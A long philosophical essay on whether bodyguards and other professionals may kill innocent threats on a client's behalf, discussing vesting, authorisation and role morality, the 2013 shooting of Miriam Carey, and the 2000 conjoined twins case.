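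Cases in which people trade tasks seem to show that vesting is possible. Mara and Tom are trapped in separate compartments of a sinking ship. Each has a control panel that can pump out either their own compartment or one that holds two strangers, but not both. The two panels control different pairs of strangers' compartments. If people may give their own lives five times the usual weight, each may save themselves. But Mara's panel has a stiff wheel that Tom could turn more easily, and Tom's has fiddly switches that suit Mara. They can operate each other's panels remotely, so they trade, and each saves the other. It would be odd if this made their conduct wrong, since everyone ends up exactly as they would have without the trade.

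The trade is much harder to accept when the story is reversed. Suppose that, from the start, Mara can only operate the panel that saves either Tom or two strangers, and Tom can only operate the one that saves either Mara or two other strangers. Neither can save themselves. Without an agreement, each must save the two strangers, so four people live and two die. If vesting works, Mara and Tom can authorise each other, and then they live and the four strangers die. They do exactly what they did after the trade, but this time the strangers would have lived without their agreement. Perhaps the original trade seemed harmless only because it made no difference to who lived.

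A defender of vesting can consistently give the same answer as before, that the four strangers were never entitled to benefit from Mara and Tom being unable to reach their own controls. But the defender must then accept that two people can talk their way out of a duty to save four. A client with a bodyguard is usually in the second situation, because people mostly need someone to act in their place when they cannot act themselves, like the man in the well, who has no gun.

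### From letting people die to killing them

Bazargan-Forward says explicitly that he defends vesting only for permissions to let more people die, not for permissions to kill. A guard who lets two strangers drown in order to save a client fails to help them, whereas a guard who vaporises the falling woman kills her. So even if he is right about vesting, justifying the guard's shot requires showing that a permission to favour one's own life can outweigh another person's right not to be killed, and not just their need for rescue, and that a client can vest this stronger permission in a guard.

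The drowning case cannot support the premise. Three meteor cases from Lazar's *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013) help to show why. In the first, two meteors are heading for separate groups of five people, and a woman can divert both, but they will then kill two other people. Lazar assumes that she may. In the second, a third meteor is heading for her, and she can harmlessly divert either that one or the other two. Lazar thinks she may save herself and leave the ten to die. In the third, the only meteor is heading for her, and diverting it will kill two people. Lazar finds it implausible that she may do that. So she may let ten people die to save herself but may not kill two to save herself, even though she may kill two to save those ten.

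Lazar argues that a duty to rescue turns a person into a resource for others. If the woman had to die for the ten, she would be used for their benefit, and there are limits to how much of this morality can require. A duty not to kill doesn't use her at all, because the two people in the last case would have been fine if she had never existed, and they ask only to be left alone. She must therefore sacrifice more to avoid killing people than to rescue them.

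The knife attack example used invented figures of 10 for a death and 30 for killing someone who is not liable. On those figures, the man in the well may not shoot if he must give his own life its usual weight, because 10 is less than 30. If he may give it five times that weight when deciding whether to kill, he has 50 against 30, and he may shoot one falling woman but not two. If he can also vest this permission in his guard, the guard may do the same. But the same calculation would also permit killing someone who is merely standing on the only footbridge by which he could escape. Anyone who accepts that he may give his own life extra weight therefore also needs a principle that protects bystanders, such as Quong's rule against using people or what belongs to them.

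Quong, Lazar and Fabre each accept a version of the premise, though Lazar bases his on duties to loved ones rather than on a preference for one's own life. Victor Tadros, David Lefkowitz and Helen Frowe reject it. According to Lazar, rejecting it is the more orthodox position, at least about loved ones, since most philosophers have held that special ties to some people cannot override serious duties not to harm others.

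In *Self Defense Necessary Force and the Ethics of Modern Warfare*, Frowe told Daniel Rhodes that, on the orthodox view, a prerogative can excuse people from saving others but cannot help to justify harming them. She thinks this view is unstable. If we had such prerogatives, they would weigh against both the duty to save others and the duty not to harm them. Since they do not help to justify harm, she argues, we have good reason to doubt that they explain why we are free not to rescue people.

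That freedom then needs another explanation. Suppose you can save either one of your own legs or both of a stranger's. Most people think that you may save your own, although it would be wrong to save one stranger's leg instead of another stranger's two. Frowe explains this without giving your own interests special weight. On this account, a duty to rescue is a duty to make yourself useful to others, and the stranger has no claim that you do so when it means losing a leg. Frowe develops the account in *Help!* (2026), which rejects the view that prerogatives explain the limits of the duty to rescue, and has a chapter on agreements to do less good than one could when saving people.

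If Frowe is right, vesting faces a problem even in the drowning case. The client may save himself because he would die if he rescued the strangers, but the guard could rescue them without any comparable sacrifice. The client's freedom to save himself comes from a limit on what others can demand of him, and nobody is demanding anything of him when the guard throws the lifebelt to the strangers. Vesting would therefore not let the guard give the client's life extra weight. An agreement might still matter, for example if the guard was at the lake only because the client had paid for him to be there, but that would be a different argument from vesting.

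In the same interview, Frowe argues more bluntly against killing on other people's behalf. If it is wrong for me to kill a woman called Alice, I can't make it permissible by getting people who hate her to nominate me. This is true, but a defender of vesting can agree, since none of those people had a permission to kill Alice in the first place. The man in the well does have one, if Quong is right. The case against the bodyguard therefore rests on Frowe's denial that the man has a permission of that kind. Her own lesser-evil reason for allowing the shot applies whoever fires, so the instruction would be unnecessary.

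### A right to get help, or reasons that someone else can act on

Fabre and Lazar both think a victim can give a defender permission to kill. Lazar describes their arguments as similar, but they start from different premises.

In *Permissible Rescue Killings* (2009), Fabre starts with the victim's right to obtain help. People's interest in staying alive is important enough to give them a right to defend themselves. If they could exercise that right only by themselves, it would be worth very little to those who are weak, old, asleep or unarmed. So the interest that supports a right to kill in self-defence also supports a right to get somebody else to do it. This argument resembles Fabre's defence of mercenaries, but it concerns the permission to kill rather than the freedom to charge for it.

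Lazar starts with people's reasons for acting. He imagines a village of a hundred families with no government. Raiders attack on horseback, each with an innocent person tied to the horse as a shield, and the villagers defend their families even though this puts the innocent people at risk. Lazar thinks the villagers' duties to protect their loved ones help justify this. Afterwards the villagers choose their best fighters to stand guard, and the raiders come back. Lazar asks why the reasons that justified defence the first time should disappear just because the villagers are better organised.

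Davis would answer that they disappear because they are personal. A father's duty to protect his son does not give a neighbour a reason to protect the son. Lazar agrees, so long as nobody has authorised the neighbour. But he thinks that if the father authorises the neighbour and the neighbour accepts, the neighbour may do what the father could have done. Lazar compares the neighbour to a bailiff collecting a debt, who would have no right to take the debtor's car without the creditor's authority.

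Some reasons require a particular person to act. A father has a reason to bring up his son himself, and he can't satisfy it by hiring a substitute. Lazar thinks protection from death is different, because what matters is that the son survives. A father who insisted on fighting off raiders himself when better fighters were available would have misunderstood his duty.

The bailiff is a better example than the apple tree, because the debtor has not agreed to let a bailiff act and is made worse off when one does. But the debtor owes the creditor the money that the bailiff collects, whereas the falling woman owes the man nothing. The example shows that a permission can cover an agent's conduct towards a third person who did not consent, but not that it can do so when that person has done nothing and still has a full right to be left alone. In that respect, the human shields resemble the woman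 more than the debtor does.

In a later paper, *Authorization and The Morality of War* (2016), Lazar applies the idea to states. He argues that authorisation lets reasons transfer from the members of a community to those who fight for it, so the same war might be proportionate if the community has authorised it and disproportionate if not. This transfer resembles vesting more than giving away a ticket, because the villagers still have their duties after they appoint guards. A bodyguard's authorisation is in one way much clearer than a soldier's, because a client can simply tell the guard what he wants. Lazar thinks that citizens authorise an army by assenting to it and providing for it, which many do without much choice.

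The two accounts have different implications when a victim has not authorised anyone to defend him. An unconscious man has the same interest in surviving as a conscious one, so an argument based on that interest can also cover people who help him without being asked. If the permission comes from authorisation, a bodyguard with standing instructions could act for an unconscious client, but a friend who had never discussed the matter with him could not.

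Lazar's argument also depends on the villagers being permitted to put innocent people's lives at risk. He reasons roughly that a person may divert a meteor from a loved one towards a stranger, because they may divert it from five strangers towards a single stranger, and may save a loved one instead of five strangers. If saving the five outweighs not killing the one, and saving the loved one outweighs saving the five, then saving the loved one should outweigh not killing the one.

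McMahan, in *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, doubts that permissions add up in this way, since what one may do can depend on the alternatives. His main objection is that the argument covers very little even if it works. Diverting a meteor redirects an existing threat and kills the stranger as a side effect, whereas soldiers mostly create new threats by firing guns, and they mean to hit people. McMahan suggests that a parent may not set off a bomb to destroy the meteor and save her child if the explosion would kill a bystander.

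This also matters in the well case, where the guard creates a new threat to the woman by deliberately firing a ray gun at her. McMahan does not dispute the step from the villagers to their guards, so his objection does not rule out authorisation, but it greatly reduces what the guards can be authorised to do.

Lazar, in *A Reply to McMahan*, answered that intention is just one of several things that make a killing more or less wrong. Others include whether the killer benefits from the victim's presence or only removes an obstacle, and whether the victim is vulnerable. Some deliberate killings may then be no worse than diverting the meteor. The man gains nothing from the falling woman's presence, so killing her is less bad than using her would be. But she is completely defenceless, which Lazar thinks makes killing her worse. He uses vulnerability to explain why killing civilians is worse than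 killing soldiers, and in this respect the falling woman is more like a civilian.

### Friends, rival guards and clients who refuse

If a bodyguard's permission to kill comes from the client's authorisation, an unpaid friend or a willing stranger can get the same permission as soon as the man under threat asks them to shoot. This makes the difference between bodyguards and strangers surprisingly small. Almost everyone in mortal danger wants help, so on this view a stranger can usually gain permission to shoot, provided the two can hear each other.

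This will lead some people to doubt that the authorisation matters so much, since it is hard to believe that the woman's life could depend on whether the man has time to shout. A defender can reply that consent often works this quickly. A surgeon may operate one second after a patient says yes but not one second before. But the patient gives up a protection of his own, while the man in the well is removing someone else's.

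The woman could also shout, authorising someone to act in her place. Suppose she too has a bodyguard, who sees the man's guard take aim. Her guard may presumably do what she would be permitted to do, which includes shooting the man's guard. Once her guard takes aim, the man's guard has his own life to defend as well. The two guards, who were both safe a moment earlier, might then each be permitted to kill the other.

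Davis accepted conflicts of this kind. Alice may try to deflect Ben, and Ben may try to land on Alice's ledge. Both permissions can hold at once, as in a contest that both sides may try to win. Davis worried that one person could have inconsistent obligations, and two guards with different clients do not. But suppose a single stranger hears both shouts. If the stranger agrees to act for both people, their lives have a weight of 5 each, and the choice is as even as it was before anyone spoke. The stranger could agree to act only for the man, but needs some ground for choosing him. Vesting explains how someone may take a side after accepting an authorisation, but not why they may accept one person's and ignore the other's. Davis's coin was meant to settle that choice. A guard who accepted the job months earlier, when nobody was falling, had no such choice to make, and this may be the best reason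 for treating a bodyguard differently from the stranger.

A client can also refuse to be defended. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, describes a man in a lift whose enemy has started to saw through the cable. A rescuer could shoot the enemy, but the man is deeply committed to non-violence and refuses. Many people think that the rescuer may not shoot, so long as the man understands the situation and nobody is coercing him. Shooting would not wrong the enemy, who is liable to be killed, but it is for the man to decide how his own life is defended.

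Parry thinks that defending a victim requires only that the victim has not validly refused, since requiring actual consent would make it wrong to defend someone who is asleep. Vesting requires more than the absence of a refusal. A guard may defend a silent client against a would-be murderer. But if only authorisation permits the guard to defend him against the falling woman, the guard needs an instruction from before or during the emergency. If the client shouts "don't shoot!", he withdraws his authorisation and the guard is then in the same position as a stranger, whatever the contract said. A client who foresaw that he might panic could ask the guard in advance to ignore him, but the guard would need good grounds for thinking that the later refusal was only panic.

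A refusal can also affect what a guard may do for other people. Parry argues that if a victim validly refuses, the benefit to that victim cannot help justify harming innocent people. Suppose that killing one innocent person is a lesser evil only if it saves at least five. A guard is protecting a family of five in the well, and all of them will die unless he shoots the woman. If one of them refuses, only four lives count in favour of shooting, and he may not shoot. The other four then die because of a decision they did not make. Parry accepts that a single refusal can have this effect, and calls the conclusion "somewhat startling".

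Many people with professional protection never authorised it, and some, such as babies, could not have. On Lazar's account, a baby's parents have their own duty to protect it and can authorise a guard to carry out that duty. But if an employer or a government assigned the guard, and neither the person protected nor anyone close to them agreed, the guard has no personal permission to act on.

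## The Secret Service and Miriam Carey, 2013: what a protective role adds

Under federal law, a sitting US president can't decline Secret Service protection, though a former president can. So if Secret Service officers may do more than a stranger to defend the president, that permission would have to come from their job rather than from the president's authorisation. A private bodyguard's permission might come from the client. In 2013 Secret Service and Capitol Police officers killed Miriam Carey, who may not have been responsible for the danger she posed.

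Miriam Carey was a 34-year-old dental hygienist from Connecticut. *U.S. Attorney's Office Concludes Investigation Into The Death Of Miriam Carey* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, 2014) describes the seven minutes before her car came to rest. At 2:13 p.m. on 3 October she drove into a restricted White House checkpoint and ignored two uniformed Secret Service officers who told her to stop. As she tried to leave, an off-duty officer put a metal bike rack in front of her car. She hit the rack, knocked him over and drove off towards the Capitol with her one-year-old daughter in the back.

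Four minutes later she stopped at a traffic circle below the Capitol. Officers hemmed her in, tried the locked doors and shouted at her to get out. She reversed into a police car and then drove forward along the pavement, forcing officers to run out of her way. Two Secret Service officers and a Capitol Police officer fired eight rounds, and investigators believe all eight missed. About a minute later, raised barriers blocked her way on the other side of the Capitol. She drove over the central median, hit another police car and reversed towards a Capitol Police officer on foot. As he ran, he and one of the two Secret Service officers each fired nine rounds. The car crashed into a kiosk. Five bullets had hit Carey, and she died in hospital. The officers found no weapon in the car. Her daughter was inside and was not seriously hurt.

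### How dangerous was she?

Much of the early coverage said that Carey had tried to ram a White House barrier. Gonnerman (2015), in *How a Confused Mom Drove Through a White House Checkpoint*, pointed out that the only barrier she hit there was the bike rack the officer was using to stop her from leaving. Her speed is also disputed. The prosecutors cited estimates of 40 to 80 miles an hour on the way to the Capitol. Montgomery (2014), in the Washington Post investigation *We want to know*, calculated that she had covered 1.3 miles in four minutes, an average of 19.5 miles an hour. She could have reached the estimated speeds briefly, but not for most of the way.

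Carey's driving was still a real threat at times, mainly to officers and other people on the road. She nearly hit another vehicle head-on, and officers had to run from her car more than once. Terrance Gainer, a former Capitol Police chief who was the Senate's sergeant-at-arms that day, told Montgomery he thought the officers had feared a suicide bomber. She had no bomb, so that threat was only apparent. The president was in the White House, at least three more security perimeters beyond the checkpoint she had entered.

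It is also unclear whether she was responsible for the danger. Her sister said that Carey was diagnosed with postpartum depression with psychosis after her daughter's birth. In December 2012 Carey told police that she was the "Prophet of Stamford" and that President Obama had put her home under surveillance. After her death, a federal official said she had believed the president was communicating with her, according to AP's *Official: Woman killed in DC chase was delusional* (2013). But her sister also said that Carey was not delusional and had been coming off her medication under a doctor's supervision. Carey had seemed fine at work the day before her death. Her family thinks she took a wrong turn and panicked when a man in ordinary clothes blocked her car.

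On Otsuka's and McMahan's account, whether Carey was liable to be killed depends largely on which of these explanations is right. If she was psychotic and did not understand what she was doing, she was not liable. A lucid driver who flees from the police through traffic knows she is endangering people, and so bears some responsibility. If Carey was a frightened mother who thought armed strangers were attacking her, her responsibility would be somewhere in between.

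The prosecutors decided in July 2014 not to charge anyone. To convict the officers of a federal civil rights crime, they would have had to prove that the force was excessive and that the officers meant to do something the law forbids. "Accident, mistake, fear, negligence and bad judgment" would not be enough. So the decision left open whether the shooting was justified, excusable or neither. "They're not saying it was justified," the family's lawyer, Eric Sanders, said in Roll Call's *No Criminal Charges in Miriam Carey Shooting at Capitol* (2014). The prosecutors later told the Post that the officers had been defending themselves and others, but declined to share their evidence.

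### What the federal rule asks

The Secret Service belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and has to keep its own policy consistent with the department's, according to GAO's *DHS Should Strengthen Use of Force Data Collection and Analysis* (2023). The department's policy in 2013, set out in Ridge's *Department of Homeland Security Policy on the Use of Deadly Force* (2004), allowed deadly force only if the officer reasonably believed that someone posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 2023 rule is nearly identical. It requires an officer to reasonably believe that the person "poses an imminent threat of death or serious bodily injury", as quoted in Just Security's *DHS, DOJ and Customs & Border Patrol Policies*.

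Neither version depends on whether the person is responsible for the threat. A spokesman for the prosecutors told Montgomery that Carey's mental health was not relevant to the legal analysis. Mental illness can still matter as evidence, though. Grady (2018), in *Department Policy on the Use of Force*, listed a person's perceived mental state among the facts that help determine whether force is reasonable. The killing of Walter Wallace Jr. in 2020 raised the further question of what the police owe to someone in a mental health crisis.

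The rule fits Thomson's view that fault is irrelevant, but the officials who wrote it need not have agreed with her. An officer cannot find out in a few seconds whether a driver is psychotic, so someone who accepted McMahan's account might write the same rule.

The rule is also no more permissive for the president's protectors than for the department's other officers. Killing someone to save the president requires the same imminent danger as killing someone to save anyone else. The 2004 policy gave protective officers only two extra powers, to fire warning shots and to shoot at a vehicle to disable it. The 2018 policy kept the second, but defined it as fire that is not meant to injure anyone.

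Gainer nevertheless told Montgomery that the Secret Service and Capitol Police have a "different responsibility, different theory and different challenges" from ordinary police. Sanders replied that the same constitutional limits apply everywhere. Both may be right. Officers near the Capitol have more reason than most to suspect that a car contains a bomb, and stronger evidence of danger can justify a shot that weaker evidence would not. But a tourist who knew what the officers knew would have the same evidence.

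### How a role might justify a killing

Defenders of role morality think that a job can add more than evidence. In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), the legal philosopher David Luban set out the usual form of their argument, which starts with an institution and ends with a particular act. For a protector, it would go like this:

1. A country is justified in having an institution that protects its leaders.
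2. That institution needs people in the role of protector.
3. Protectors can do their job only if they put their charge's safety first.
4. Putting the charge first requires this shot.

This argument, unlike one from contract or authorisation, gives outsiders a reason to care about the guard's duties, because the institution may benefit them too.

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), Arthur Applbaum argues that describing an act in professional terms does not make the plain description false. People in professional roles often defend themselves by redescribing what they do. A lawyer who misleads a jury says that this is advocacy and not deception, and a protector could likewise say, "I'm not killing a woman, I'm defending the president." Some acts exist only within a practice, as nobody could hit a home run if there were no baseball. But people could shoot and kill someone even if the Secret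 Service did not exist. Whatever wrong the shot does the woman under the plain description still needs a justification.

Applbaum's main example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the French monarchy and then the Revolution, and guillotined the king he had once worked for. If holding the office of executioner were enough to justify Sanson's killings, it would justify all of them, regardless of who was in power or whether the person deserved to die.

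Defenders of role obligations have a good reply that doesn't rely on redescription. In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), John Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. A judge must acquit a defendant whose guilt the prosecution has failed to prove, even if the judge thinks the defendant is guilty. The defendant's victims may suffer as a result, but they too have reason to want courts that work this way. Similarly, a protector could admit that shooting the woman harms her, but argue that she had reason to accept the institution that required it. This argument meets Applbaum's demand for a justification that takes account of the person harmed.

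Whether the reply works depends on what the institution does for outsiders. Suppose that one person in ten has a bodyguard, that bodyguards always shoot anyone who is about to fall on a client, and that no guard defends the person falling. Everyone is equally likely to be the person at the bottom of a well or the person falling into it. Without a shot, the person at the bottom always dies and the person falling always lives.

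| | Chance of surviving at the bottom | Chance of surviving the fall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a guard | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| One in ten has a guard, and you do | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| One in ten has a guard, and you don't | 0% | 90% | 45% |

The guards save no lives overall. They improve their clients' chances and slightly worsen everybody else's, so the nine in ten without a guard have a good reason to reject the practice. Giving everyone a guard would not help, because the average would go back to 50 per cent. Outsiders have reason to accept the practice only if the guards protect something that benefits people besides their clients.

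### Loyalty to the charge and the value of the office

A protective role could give protectors a reason for partiality, that is, for giving their charge's life more weight than other people's. Parents and friends are partial because of a relationship, but a protector may hardly know the person they are guarding, and may guard someone else next week. Suppose two officers are standing at the top of the well, and one finished a shift five minutes ago. If partiality from the role justified shooting the falling woman, only the officer on duty would be permitted to shoot her. It is hard to believe that her right not to be killed depends on who is on shift.

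This kind of partiality is more plausible as a reason for choosing whom to rescue. The lifeguard hired to watch one child has a reason to save that child first, but that reason does not permit killing someone else, and the same is true of a bodyguard. Someone might still feel that a bodyguard is permitted to do more than a passer-by, but no experiment seems to have tested whether people generally allow protectors to kill a nonresponsible threat when they would forbid a stranger to.

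The role also directs officers to protect a public office, and losing the person who holds it could harm millions of people. Suppose the man in the well is a president in the middle of negotiations to prevent a war, and nobody else can finish them. Shooting the woman could then be the lesser evil. If killing one innocent person is justified only when it saves at least five, the president's survival must benefit other people at least as much as saving four more lives would. The same reasoning would apply to the only doctor on an island during an epidemic, so it doesn't depend on presidents mattering more than other people.

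The value of the president's office gives a stranger as much reason to protect the president as it gives an officer. That reason would be much weaker for a former president, or for a president whose deputy could take over smoothly. It could even count against the person being protected. If the president were falling down a well and a protector were guarding an ordinary citizen at the bottom, the public interest would favour letting the president land on the citizen. So the value of the office explains why a country employs protectors, but it gives them no permission to kill that other people lack.

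The fear of a bomb near the Capitol is a reason of the same kind. Suppose a bomb would kill fifty people and shooting the driver would prevent it. Under a five-to-one ratio, shooting an innocent driver would require at least a one-in-ten chance that the bomb exists. The shots at Carey are harder to justify because they also endangered her daughter, who was a bystander whichever view of liability is right. Officers had looked into the car at close range, though they may not have seen her. Gainer told Montgomery that a baby in the car would not have given a suspected suicide bomber "a free pass", but that shooting would have been a terrible decision to make.

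### Taking the bullet

Most people associate bodyguards with a duty to put themselves between an attacker and the person they protect. When John Hinckley shot at President Ronald Reagan in 1981, the Secret Service agent Tim McCarthy turned towards the gunfire and was shot in the abdomen while another agent pushed Reagan into a car. Other people wrestled Hinckley to the ground without shooting him. A jury later found Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity.

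This duty affects a version of the well case in which the bodyguard is at the bottom beside the client, with the ray gun. The bodyguard can shoot the falling woman, or can push the client aside and let her land on the bodyguard instead, which will break both the bodyguard's legs but kill nobody. If Thomson is right that the woman is liable, a stranger in the same position might be allowed to shoot, because the only other way to save the man is to accept two broken legs, which morality cannot require of a stranger. It is harder for the bodyguard to make this argument, since accepting such injuries is part of the job. The bodyguard must therefore consider shielding the client, which makes the shot unnecessary.

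A bodyguard might answer that he owes the duty to accept injury to the client, and only when nothing else will save the client. Here the gun would save him, and the woman has no claim on the bodyguard's loyalty. But necessity requires a defender to use a less harmful option unless it would harm the defender too much, and a bodyguard who has already agreed to risk broken legs for this client cannot easily claim that broken legs are too much. The alternative is to kill a woman who agreed to no risk at all. This reasoning is weaker if shielding the client means certain death, which hardly any job can require.

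Shielding may also create a loophole. A guard at the top of the well is in no danger, so the permission Quong gives people to favour their own lives does not apply. But suppose the guard jumps in and lands beneath the woman. The guard's life is now at stake, and shooting her in self-defence would also save the client. Surely guards cannot gain permission to kill her by jumping into her path when they could have stayed out of it. Federal policy contains a similar idea. The department tells its officers to avoid unreasonably putting themselves in positions where deadly force is their only option, and Just Security quotes a 2021 border agency policy that forbids officers to block a vehicle with their bodies. The off-duty officer with the bike rack did something similar, though nobody fired at Carey until she reached the Capitol.

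### Several defenders, and what they know how to do

Protectors usually work in teams, and this affects which harms are necessary. Suppose one defender can stop an attack by inflicting five units of harm, and another can stop it by inflicting three. If necessity compares only each defender's own options, either may act. *Necessity and Other-Defence* argues that it should compare the options of everyone pursuing the same defensive aim, so only the three units are permissible. Its reason is that defensive harm is justified as a way to avert a threat, not as a punishment, so it should not matter who inflicts it.

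The paper adapts McMahan's careful motorist example. The pedestrian can survive by blowing up the car with a grenade, but a rescuer can and will burst its tyres with a spike strip, which will only injure the driver. It seems clear that the pedestrian may not throw the grenade. On theories that make necessity a condition of liability, the driver is not liable to be killed, and the grenade would wrong him. Likewise, if a second guard is about to catch the falling woman in a net, the guard with the ray gun may not shoot her, even if shooting is the only thing that guard can do.

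If a guard has no way of knowing about the net, shooting may be permissible given the evidence they have, though not given all the facts. But *Necessity and Other-Defence* suggests that defenders may have a duty to reduce their uncertainty by getting others to act. This is much easier for protectors who carry radios and train together than for strangers who meet at a well. If the guard's organisation could have told them about the net and didn't, the organisation is to blame, though the guard may not be.

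Whether it was necessary to shoot Carey in her last seconds depends on what the officers were trying to do, because necessity compares ways of achieving the same aim. If they were trying to save the officer behind her car, he could run out of its way, and was doing so. Under the Justice Department's rule, which Just Security also quotes, moving out of a vehicle's path is explicitly an alternative to shooting. The Homeland Security rule on moving vehicles doesn't mention this alternative. If the officers were trying to stop her before she hit somebody else, they had barriers and patrol cars, but she had escaped a ring of police a minute before. Shooting is easier to defend for that purpose, although a car with an unconscious driver can also kill people.

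A team can also mislead its own members. The Capitol went into lockdown because of a report of "shots fired", but the police had fired all of them. An officer who heard only the report could reasonably have concluded that the driver was armed, even though she was no more dangerous than before.

Training can give officers more harmless options. Someone who has only a gun, and can't use anything else, might be permitted to shoot an attacker whom a trained officer would have to restrain. Training can also keep officers out of situations in which shooting seems to be the only option. After more than a dozen shootings since the previous year, US immigration authorities began to require specific training before officers could stop vehicles, according to AP's *New ICE guidance bans high-speed car chases and sets tighter rules* (2026).

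In September 2014 a man with a knife in his pocket jumped the White House fence and ran far into the building. Secret Service officers tackled him without firing a shot. Gainer noted that some commentators thought the officers had shown too much restraint.

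## The separation of conjoined twins, 2000: a professional responsible for both people

In 2000, surgeons in Manchester were treating conjoined twins, one of whom was slowly killing the other. Unlike a bodyguard or a Secret Service officer, who has one side to protect, the surgeons were responsible for both. They wanted to save the twin who was being killed, but only an operation that would kill her sister could do so, and the hospital asked the English courts whether it would be lawful. The courts decided that it would. Professionals hardly ever get a ruling in advance that they may kill someone who is not responsible for the threat she poses.

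The Court of Appeal's *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001) calls the girls Jodie and Mary. Their parents, devout Roman Catholics from the Maltese island of Gozo, had come to Manchester for specialist care, and the twins were born on 8 August 2000, joined at the pelvis. Each had her own brain, heart and lungs, but Mary's brain was severely underdeveloped, her heart hardly pumped, and she had almost no working lung tissue. Jodie's aorta ran into Mary's, so Jodie's heart and lungs kept both of them alive. A cardiologist compared the load on Jodie's heart to that of supplying a ten-foot person.

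The hospital expected Jodie's heart to fail within three to six months, which would kill both twins. Specialists from Great Ormond Street, the London children's hospital, thought the twins might live for many months or even a few years, but nobody disputed that Jodie's heart would eventually fail. If surgeons separated the twins in a planned operation, Mary would die within minutes. The hospital put Jodie's risk of dying at about 6 per cent, and Great Ormond Street put it at 1 or 2 per cent. If the surgeons waited for an emergency, her risk would rise to about 60 per cent. Jodie would need more surgery after a planned separation, but her doctors expected her to walk and to have a normal lifespan.

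The parents refused the operation because they could not agree to kill one daughter to save the other, and wanted to leave the outcome to God. They also worried about how they would look after a disabled child on a small island. The first judge allowed the operation, comparing it to withdrawing a feeding tube from a patient. Three appeal judges, Alan Ward, Henry Brooke and Robert Walker, rejected that comparison because the surgeons would cut into Mary's body and actively cause her death. But on 22 September they also allowed the operation, each for different reasons.

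The surgeons operated in November. Mary died very soon after they cut the aorta, as Brooke recalled in *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case* (2015). Jodie went home the following June, and at 14 she was well and hoped to become a doctor.

Jodie did not authorise the surgeons to kill Mary, so something else must have permitted them to do it. Jodie was a few weeks old, and her parents, who would normally have spoken for her, refused consent to the operation. Davis doubted in 1984 that a doctor may act on a pregnant woman's permission to favour her own life, but in Manchester nobody had even offered the surgeons such a permission.

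### Three judges, three justifications

In English law, a surgeon who knows that an operation is virtually certain to kill someone normally counts as intending to kill them. The judges also had to deal with an 1884 case in which shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten the ship's boy. The court rejected the sailors' plea of necessity and convicted them of murder. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Coleridge, asked who could judge such a necessity and how anyone could measure the comparative value of lives. In his lecture *To Die or Not to Die*, Ward (2016) called the twins' case the most difficult decision he ever had to make.

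The first of Ward's two arguments was that the doctors had conflicting duties, since they owed it to Mary not to operate and to Jodie to operate. They could not do both, so the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. Ward insisted that the twins' lives were equally valuable, and compared only what the operation would do for each of them. Jodie would gain a fairly normal life, and Mary, who was going to die anyway, would lose a few months. The doctors' professional role has some weight in this argument, because a surgeon with no duty to Jodie would not have faced the same conflict. But the role only entitles them to choose, and what they may choose depends on which evil is the lesser.

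The second argument, about self-defence, used the example of a six-year-old boy firing a gun at everyone in a school playground. The boy is too young to commit a crime, but Ward thought it would clearly be lawful to kill him to protect the others. He saw no essential difference between killing the boy and killing Mary to defend Jodie, since Mary would cause Jodie's death "as surely as a slow drip of poison". Ward called this "quasi-self-defence". He refused to call Mary an unjust aggressor because he thought the term wholly inappropriate for a helpless baby.

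The boy, however, is acting, and Mary was not. Thomson takes a similar step when she argues from the drugged driver to the man falling off a cliff, and anyone who rejects that step will reject this one too. Ward himself guessed that the boy was not morally innocent, which nobody would say of Mary. The boy is also threatening a whole playground, so killing him could be the lesser evil even if he keeps his right not to be killed. The example would test self-defence better if he were aiming at a single classmate, but then the answer would be less obvious.

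Brooke said later that he and Walker would not accept the comparison. Even Jodie's lawyer conceded that Mary's dependence on her was not "unlawful violence", which the European Convention on Human Rights requires before anyone may kill to defend another person.

Brooke relied on necessity instead. He took three conditions from the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen:

1. The act is necessary to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil.
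2. It goes no further than is reasonably necessary for that purpose.
3. The evil it inflicts is not disproportionate to the evil it avoids.

None of these conditions requires the person killed to be an aggressor. Brooke also had to answer Lord Coleridge's question about who decides which life to take. He said nobody had to pick a victim in this case, because Mary was "self-designated for a very early death".

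Two of the examples in his judgment illustrate this idea. When a ferry sank at Zeebrugge in 1987, a young man froze on a rope ladder and blocked the escape of dozens of people in the water. After ten minutes an army corporal told others to push him off, and nobody saw him again. The legal scholar John Smith argued that the young man, though not at fault, had in effect chosen himself as the one to die by not moving. In the other example, rabbis advising the parents of conjoined twins in Philadelphia in 1977 imagined a man whose parachute fails to open and who grabs another parachutist's legs. They reasoned that if one parachute cannot hold both men, the second may kick the first away, because the first was already "designated for death".

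Being in the way and being certain to die are different reasons for choosing who dies. The man on the ladder was in the way but might have lived, whereas the falling parachutist was going to die whatever happened. Mary was both a danger to Jodie and certain to die. But predictions of death can be wrong. Brooke and Walker both discussed the mountaineer Simon Yates, who held his partner Joe Simpson on a rope over a precipice for an hour, then cut the rope to save himself. Simpson landed on a snowy ice bridge and survived.

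Walker relied mainly on the surgeons' purpose, which was to save Jodie and give each twin a body of her own. They would foresee Mary's death without aiming at it, and she would die because her body had never been able to keep her alive. Walker also thought the operation was in Mary's interests, because staying alive offered her nothing except possible pain, and separation would give her "bodily integrity" even in death. Ward disagreed about Mary's interests and was not sure whether Walker thought the operation would cause her death at all.

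It is hard to see how a few minutes of bodily integrity under anaesthetic could benefit Mary. Walker's point about purpose is more persuasive, since the surgeons would have been delighted if she had somehow survived. They also didn't need any part of her body. The lead surgeon said that using some of her skin to help close Jodie's wound would be prudent but not necessary. The operation therefore seems to respect Quong's rule against using people. But a guard who vaporises the falling woman destroys her body to get it out of the way, and it is much less natural to call her death a side effect. Walker's reasoning fits Alice better, because tugging the rope only moves Ben aside, though he then falls to his death.

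### If Mary could have lived

The ruling is little help with the woman in the well, because everyone expected both twins to die without the operation. Surgery was expected to shorten Mary's life by some months or perhaps a few years and give Jodie most of a lifetime. That difference is large enough for an ordinary lesser-evil justification, so Otsuka and McMahan could accept the result while denying that Mary was liable to be killed. Some people would still reject the result. The Archbishop of Westminster told the Court of Appeal that a lethal assault on one person is a grave injustice even when it preserves another's life.

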